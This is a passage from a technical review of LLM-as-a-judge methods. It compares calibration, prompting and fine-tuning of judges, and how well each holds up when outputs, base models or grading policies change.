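The labels should also come from the task at hand. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections for 13 judges on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarization. A correction fitted on one task and applied to another did harm in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling with just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. Part of the difference may be because the transferred correction had two numbers to fit, while temperature scaling has one.

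### Confidence with examples in the prompt

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion parameters up to eight examples of classification and reasoning tasks. In most settings with few examples, accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) rose together. On film reviews, one example raised the largest model's accuracy from 60.7% to 93.0% and its ECE from 0.083 to 0.163. With eight examples, its accuracy was 96.4% and its ECE was back down to 0.080.

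The increase is less alarming than it looks because more than half of the 0.163 must have been underconfidence. A model that is right 93% of the time can be overconfident by at most 7 points on average. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the difference matters to a developer who sends uncertain verdicts to people. With an underconfident model, those people would spend extra time checking correct verdicts but miss few mistakes.

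The study also found that temperature scaling barely helped, but a correction that averages the scaled confidence within bins brought the error below 0.1. Newer results for temperature scaling are better. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) tested Phi-4-mini, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks including toxic-comment detection, which is close to judging. More examples usually raised accuracy, but calibration error improved only slightly on average and sometimes got worse.

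They then used the examples a second time, as labels for temperature scaling. The model predicts each example's label before reading it, so a program can compare the model's confidence with whether the prediction was correct. With randomly chosen examples, this reduced average ECE from 0.257 to 0.091 for Phi and from 0.102 to 0.073 for Qwen. One likely reason is that current chat models are mostly overconfident, and a single temperature can correct an error that always goes in the same direction. A small model trained to predict correctness from the same comparisons reduced ECE further, to 0.072 for Phi and 0.049 for Qwen. Both temperature scaling and the small model need access to token probabilities.

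Examples helped a judge's confidence much more when Jung and colleagues spread them over several prompts. They wrote five prompts, each with five examples labelled by a different person, and averaged the judge's probabilities. GPT-4-turbo's ECE on chatbot replies fell from 0.217 to 0.095, while its accuracy rose by only one point. When they assigned the labels at random, the ECE still fell to 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore required no information about human preferences and probably came from averaging over different prompts.

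### Confidence after fine-tuning

The 2023 study also found that Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat were more accurate but worse calibrated than the base models they were fine-tuned from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several later studies that found the same pattern. However, this fine-tuning turned base models into chatbots and did not use a judge's labels.

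The training objective helps explain when fine-tuning makes a judge's confidence less trustworthy. Suppose people passed 70% of a group of answers that the judge can't tell apart, and the judge gives each a probability p of passing. The next-token loss averages −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts gives an average reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. This reward therefore pushes the judge toward certainty even where people disagree.

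In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in different ways on the same data and compared how reliable its confidence was. Supervised training reduced its average expected calibration error (ECE) over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable. On three of the tasks, the model judged whether its own answer was correct, and its confidence was the probability it gave to "Yes". Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the supervised training may mostly have corrected miscalibration which that earlier training had caused.

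Results for actual judges are more mixed. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured the ECE of the J1 judges, which were trained with reinforcement learning to compare answers, and of the same models without that training. The table shows results on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Judge | Stated number, before → after training | Ten samples, before → after training |
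|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 → 0.213 | 0.154 → 0.261 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 → 0.105 | 0.137 → 0.109 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 → 0.074 | 0.202 → 0.128 |

Training made the smallest judge's confidence worse and the largest one's better, so the argument about rewards can't fully explain the results. Radharapu and colleagues lowered ECE to between 0.018 and 0.075 for all six judges with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. They trained the probe on labelled pairs from the same collection. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark it had not seen, its confidence estimates were too low, and it did worse than the judges' stated confidence in every case.

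Developers can also train a judge to state accurate probabilities. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had judges state the probability p that answer B was better than A, and gave a reward of 1 − (p − label)², where the label is 1 if the rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. If a share q of raters prefthe B answer, the squared term averages q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p = q, so a judge gets the highest average reward by reporting the actual share.

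| Source of confidence | Gemma-2-9B: ECE | Brier | Qwen-2.5-7B: ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.145 | 0.169 | 0.197 |
| Token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Supervised training on probabilities | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Reinforcement learning with this reward | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.110 |

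Reinforcement learning did not change Gemma's ECE compared with untrained reasoning. Its Brier score improved because the trained judge was right on 87% of pairs, up from 79%. For Qwen, both measures improved considerably. Contextual calibration, the "N/A" method described earlier, made Gemma's ECE worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced all the labels by answering as different invented people, so these figures show how well the judges learned the spread of Gemini's answers rather than the spread of human opinion.

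### Predicting a judge's scores from 160 prompts

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (June 2026), Zhang, Shan and colleagues asked how much training a model needs to predict the scores a judge will give its answers. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been trained as a chatbot. The model answered a question, then predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

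Training alternated between two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded good answers and accurate score predictions. In the second, the researchers replaced the predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores and trained the model only on those score tokens. Training ran for 15 rounds on 160 prompts.

The study defines calibration as (1 − average error / 9)², so perfect predictions score 1. This is neither ECE nor a measure of agreement with people. With only a few examples in its prompt, the base model scored 0.63 on one test set and 0.50 to 0.70 on three others. These results are better than random guessing, but always predicting GPT-5.4's most typical scores also beats random guessing. Training raised the 0.63 to 0.73, reducing the average error from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts.

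Better answers might have been easier to predict, since good answers get similar scores. This can't explain much of the gain on the other three test sets, where answer quality hardly changed but the measure rose by 0.04 to 0.11.

After training, the predictions also agreed better with two judges not used in training. On the first test set, the measure rose from 0.59 to 0.67 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.65 to 0.71 against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Repeating the training with Llama-3-8B-Base gave a larger gain, from 0.50 to 0.75 against GPT-5.4. But language-model judges share many mistakes, and the study used no human labels, so it does not show that the model can predict when a person would disagree with it. The study also did only one training run per model. Its results suggest that repeated training on a small set of prompts can bring out an ability the model mostly has already.

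### Choosing a threshold from labels

No published experiment seems to compare a judge's confidence when it has examples in its prompt with the same judge's confidence after fine-tuning on the same human labels. The 160-prompt study comes closest, but it measured predicted scores rather than confidence and gave the trained model far more data.

A developer can make the comparison without perfect percentages by using the method that Jung and colleagues used in place of the failed 90% rule. They ran the judge on 500 human-labelled pairs and started with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999. They then lowered the threshold step by step, each time calculating an upper bound on how often the accepted verdicts would disagree with people, and stopped before the bound passed 10%. This works with any confidence figure as long as higher confidence generally goes with fewer disagreements.

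The procedure was tested on a chain of three judges, in which Mistral 7B passed its uncertain cases to GPT-3.5-turbo, which passed its own to GPT-4-turbo. The accepted verdicts reached 90% agreement in 90.8% of the random splits, compared with 42% for the simple rule, but the chain accepted only 56% of the pairs and left the rest for people. A developer with both a prompted and a trained judge could run this procedure on each and keep the one that leaves fewer outputs for people for the same target agreement rate.

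## How well does each method hold up when the outputs or the standards change?

Both methods need upkeep. A prompted judge is easier to update, but it may not follow a new standard that conflicts with its earlier training. A fine-tuned judge keeps applying the old standard until someone retrains it, unless it was trained to follow whatever standard the prompt gives.

Suppose a developer uses a judge to grade a chatbot's answers to chemistry questions, including the one about sodium. Later, a newer chatbot may write the answers, users may start asking about organic chemistry, or the provider may retire the judge's base model. The teachers may also revise the criterion, for instance, by deciding that "arranged like neon" is enough to imply an inner shell. The table lists what the developer has to redo in each case.

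| Change | Prompted judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| A new model writes the outputs | Replace some examples with the new model's outputs | Label new outputs, and retrain if agreement has fallen |
| New kinds of question arrive | Add a few examples of the new kind | Label answers to many new questions and retrain |
| The judge gets a new base model | Keep the wording, but recheck the examples and the pass mark | Train the new model on the stored labels |
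| Someone revises the criterion | Reword the criterion and correct the verdicts on the examples | Relabel the affected records and retrain |

### Answers from newer models

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on trained judges. The researchers used questions with known answers from DeepScaleR (olympiad-style mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from 14 fields). Older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. The researchers paired a right and a wrong answer by the same model and asked judges to pick the right one. A judge had to choose correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

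They trained judges from three base models on judgments written by GPT-4o. Supervised training taught the judges to imitate the correct judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made correct judgments more likely relative to incorrect ones, and a third method combined the two. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems that were not in the training data.

| Base model | Training | Trained on older answers, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
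|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% | |
| | Supervised | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% | |
| | Supervised | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% | |
| | Supervised | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
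| | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and Singh and colleagues conclude that these judges are not future-proof. But the untrained models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average loss was about 3.5 points for both groups, so the newer answers were apparently harder to judge, perhaps because stronger models make more convincing mistakes.

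The gain from retraining on newer answers is a better measure of how much outdated training hurts a judge. That gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and was smallest with supervised training. Outdated training was still far better than none. With DPO, training on older answers raised Mistral 24B 27 points above its untrained version, and training on newer answers raised it 32 points.

A developer who retrains a judge on newer answers can probably use it for older ones too. On older answers, the retrained judges did between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on older ones. All the effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the researchers tested only the two Mistral judges. Those judges lost at most 1.8 points on newer answers, and retraining improved them by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

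The researchers also tried updating an existing judge with one pass over the newer answers instead of training from scratch. They report that this nearly closed the gap for the two Mistral judges, but their published accuracies do not support that. On newer answers to new problems, the update changed the Mistral judges' accuracy by less than a point and raised Llama's by 3.3 points, while training from scratch raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points. A longer update might have worked better.

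The study did not include judges with examples in their prompts, so it can't show whether such judges hold up better. The untrained models did worse on harder outputs, which suggests that prompting alone does nothing to prevent that drop.

### Questions the judge has not seen

Singh and colleagues also compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to the training questions with their accuracy on answers to new questions from the same collections. On mathematics, 17 of the 18 trained judges did worse on the new questions. Mistral 24B, trained with both methods on newer answers, fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. The untrained models' accuracy hardly differed between the two sets of questions, so the gap comes from training, possibly because judges remember the answers to questions they have already seen.

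The trained judges still did better than the untrained ones on new questions. The gap between their performance on familiar and new questions mainly means that a test on familiar questions overstates how well a judge will do later. Developers who always ask the same questions, as in an exam, can benefit from a judge's memory of them.

All these questions came from collections the judges had trained on. Early trained judges had more trouble when the test differed more from their training. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them, JudgeLM, Prometheus, PandaLM and Auto-J, on each other's test sets. Each did well on its own set. On Prometheus's, its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But Prometheus had learned to score single answers, and when it had to choose between two, it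 was right on only 25% of JudgeLM's pairs. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54%, still far below GPT-4's 84%.

The fine-tuned judges also tended to prefer polished answers to correct ones. On four test sets in which the wrong answer looked better than the right one, they chose correctly on 17% to 47% of pairs, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Changing their instructions often had no effect. Auto-J was right on 58% of factual questions when its prompt asked about facts and 60% with its usual prompt, though a new prompt did raise its accuracy on safety from 72% to 87%. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned these models into single-task classifiers that could not serve as a general substitute for GPT-4.

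Adding two to four examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test set from 82% to 69%. The researchers present this as a limitation of trained judges, but their argument is weaker here because examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test set, from 76% to 65%. They picked the examples at random, and a better choice might have helped both models.

Later trained judges have partly overcome these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking at applying several written policies. However, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that safety judges for images usually learn one fixed policy, and that their developers test them only on that policy. Good results for such a judge are weak evidence of how it would handle another policy.

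### The same examples in a prompt and in training

Researchers have compared the two methods on the same labels for tasks other than judging, and their results disagree.

In early comparisons, models seemed to generalize better from examples in a prompt than from fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that most of these comparisons prompted a very large model, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, but fine-tuned a much smaller one, such as RoBERTa with 350 million. They repeated the comparison with seven sizes of one model, OPT, using 16 examples for each method. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A harder test used sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, such as "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse".

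On the harder test, fine-tuning was 8 to 12 points more accurate than prompting with examples at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, but the methods were about equal at 30 billion, so model size had explained much of the earlier gap. Results varied widely with the choice of examples under both methods. Fifty labelled items from the harder test were enough to tell which saved versions of a fine-tuned model generalized well. A developer could likewise label 50 outputs from a new chatbot and use them to choose between versions of a judge.

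In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash generalized better from documents in its prompt than from fine-tuning on the same documents. They invented facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether the model could draw conclusions from them, such as that glon are less dangerous than femp. On facts about fictional celebrities, it answered reversed questions correctly almost every time with the documents in its prompt and almost never after fine-tuning. The advantage was smaller on a richer set of invented facts about animals and objects, and it nearly disappeared for categories with only one fact in the training data.

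The researchers largely fixed the problem by having a model write out conclusions from the training documents and adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning then often matched or beat prompting. Developers could adapt this to judging by adding reworded criteria and paraphrased answers with the same verdict, though no one has tested whether that helps a judge in the same way.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, using artificial languages made of symbols that no model could already know. They showed 18 open models strings that followed a grammar, then tested whether each model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one symbol added, removed or replaced. Fine-tuning worked better for most models, and with about 500 examples, all of them separated valid from invalid strings almost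 perfectly. Prompting results depended much more on the model and on which symbols the language used. When the researchers changed rules in the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both handled only the smallest change.

The artificial-language task is the most like judging, because telling a valid string from one with a single error is like telling a good answer from a near miss. Its result fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning works better when labels are plentiful and the outputs stay the same. The invented-facts task is less like judging, since a judge has to apply a standard rather than deduce facts. All three studies used models that are now old or small.

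These experiments tested whether a model could extend what it had learned to a case no one had told it about. But when teachers revise a criterion, the developer knows what has changed and can write it down, so the important question is whether the judge follows the new instruction.

### A new base model for the judge

A judge's verdicts can change when its base model changes, even if the prompt stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same rubric. The table shows how the version change affected the scores.

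| Change of version | Average score | Top 30% of proposals that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Higher by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Higher, but almost all scores identical | 59% |

Some of the changes in the top 30% would occur even if the same version scored the proposals twice. The Mistral result is much more serious, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, and its count of defects separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so only the step from assessment to score had failed. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not occur in code review.

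Zhang and Yang recommend correcting the scores if a new version of the judge is only stricter or more lenient. If it ranks outputs differently, they recommend scoring the outputs again, because a correction can't restore the old order. If it gives nearly everything the same score, they advise against using it with that prompt. About 200 test calls on outputs of known quality can show which problem is present.

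A newer version of a judge is not reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions or sizes of a judge. Only two showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, and both came from replacing a very small Qwen model with one more than twice its size.

Written criteria transfer fairly well between base models. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for one small judge, then gave its rubrics to three others. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge on RewardBench 2 was 62.4% with these rubrics and 39.7% with rubrics from a model without that training. The gain for OLMo 3, a judge from another model family, was only 3.4 points. Developers have to retrain a soft prompt or LoRA adapter when they change the base model.

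One advantage of a trained judge is that a developer who runs an open model decides when to replace it, whereas the provider of a hosted model may update it without notice.

### A revised criterion

A developer can give a prompted judge a new criterion within seconds, but the judge may keep applying its own. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested ten general models and three models specially trained for safety work on judging whether requests to a chatbot are safe. People had labelled each request by topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the right verdict under any policy.

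The standard policy classified serious content in five categories as unsafe. One revision classified all content about self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of the five categories as unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe requests, fell from 67% under the standard policy to 58% and 54% under the revisions.

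When the researchers removed the policy, the judges were about as accurate as before, measured against the standard policy. They had evidently been applying a notion of safety learned in training, which happened to match the standard policy. An ordinary test of agreement with people would not have revealed this.

The judges could follow unusual instructions that did not conflict with their own notion of harm. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges were right on more than 95% of texts about sports and other harmless topics. *CourtGuard* (2026) similarly reports that a prompted judge reached 90% accuracy after its developers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. But when Alloula and colleagues applied the ball-sports policy to harmful requests, the Claude models and two smaller judges wrongly flagged more than 15% of them as unsafe.

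When the researchers removed the word "unsafe" and asked the judges to sort requests into category 1 and category 2, using the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Accuracy under the revised policies rose in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 58% to 68%. In another it fell from 68% to 49%, so developers should test this change before relying on it.

Judges were more likely to use information that they didn't already have. On 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. Explanations did not consistently help with the multilingual requests, probably because most judges could already interpret the regional terms.

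These experiments varied written policies, so they did not test whether examples labelled under the new policy would change more verdicts. GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, but newer models may behave differently. Safety is probably a hard case, because developers train models extensively on what counts as harmful. A prompted judge is more likely to accept a grading rule that "arranged like neon" implies an inner shell than a new definition of harm.

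For the trained chemistry judge, the same revision makes some training labels wrong. People have to find every answer that only implies the inner shell, change its label from UNMET to MET, and retrain the judge. Rewording the criterion in the prompt may have little effect if every training record contained the same criterion. Two of the three trained safety judges, Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, did clearly worse than the other judges on the ball-sports policy. The third, gpt-oss-safeguard, which was trained to read policies, did not.

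Developers who expect the standards to change can train a judge to apply different policies. The training data for *SingGuard* (2026), a safety judge for text and images, includes varied policies and labels that change with the policy. If the same output is acceptable under one policy and a violation under another, a judge can't get both right without reading the policy. To test whether a judge follows the policy, the benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) keeps an image the same and changes the policy so that the correct verdict reverses. Some of the benchmark's policies do not appear in the training data.

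Smaller corrections may not require retraining. The system in *LiSA* (2026) leaves the judge's weights unchanged and turns mistakes reported by users into written rules, which it stores and gives to the judge in similar cases. If a revision only makes the standard stricter or more lenient overall, moving the pass mark may also be enough.

A prompted judge is the quickest to update to a revised standard if its earlier training doesn't conflict with that standard. A judge fine-tuned to read varied policies can be updated nearly as quickly. A judge fine-tuned on a single standard takes the most work to update, but retraining may be worthwhile if a prompted judge keeps reverting to the standard from its earlier training.

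### Testing against fresh labels

After any of these changes, the developer needs to measure agreement with people again. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied how to do this continuously. Their judges scored a stream of 500 turns from shopping conversations, and a program periodically rewrote the rubric or chose new examples using the human ratings collected so far. By default, it made these updates after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 turns. When the researchers changed the mix of human scores in the stream, the updates could restore the judges' accuracy. No update method or schedule was best for both judges. The researchers also had human ratings for every turn, which few developers would have.

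To detect changes in the judge, *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of outputs with human labels and having the judge rescore it from time to time. The outputs and labels stay the same, so a lasting change in the scores must come from the judge. But the fixed set can't show whether the judge scores a new chatbot's answers accurately, so people have to label a fresh sample of those answers. If agreement is lower on the fresh sample but unchanged on the fixed set, the new outputs are the likely cause.

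Revising the criterion makes some of the old labels wrong, and a random sample may contain few outputs that the revision affects. Suppose a judge was right on 90 of 100 outputs, and the revision reverses the correct verdict on five. If the judge ignores the revision, it would still be right on about 86, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The developer should therefore also collect perhaps 30 outputs whose correct verdict has changed. The same judge would get only about three of those right.
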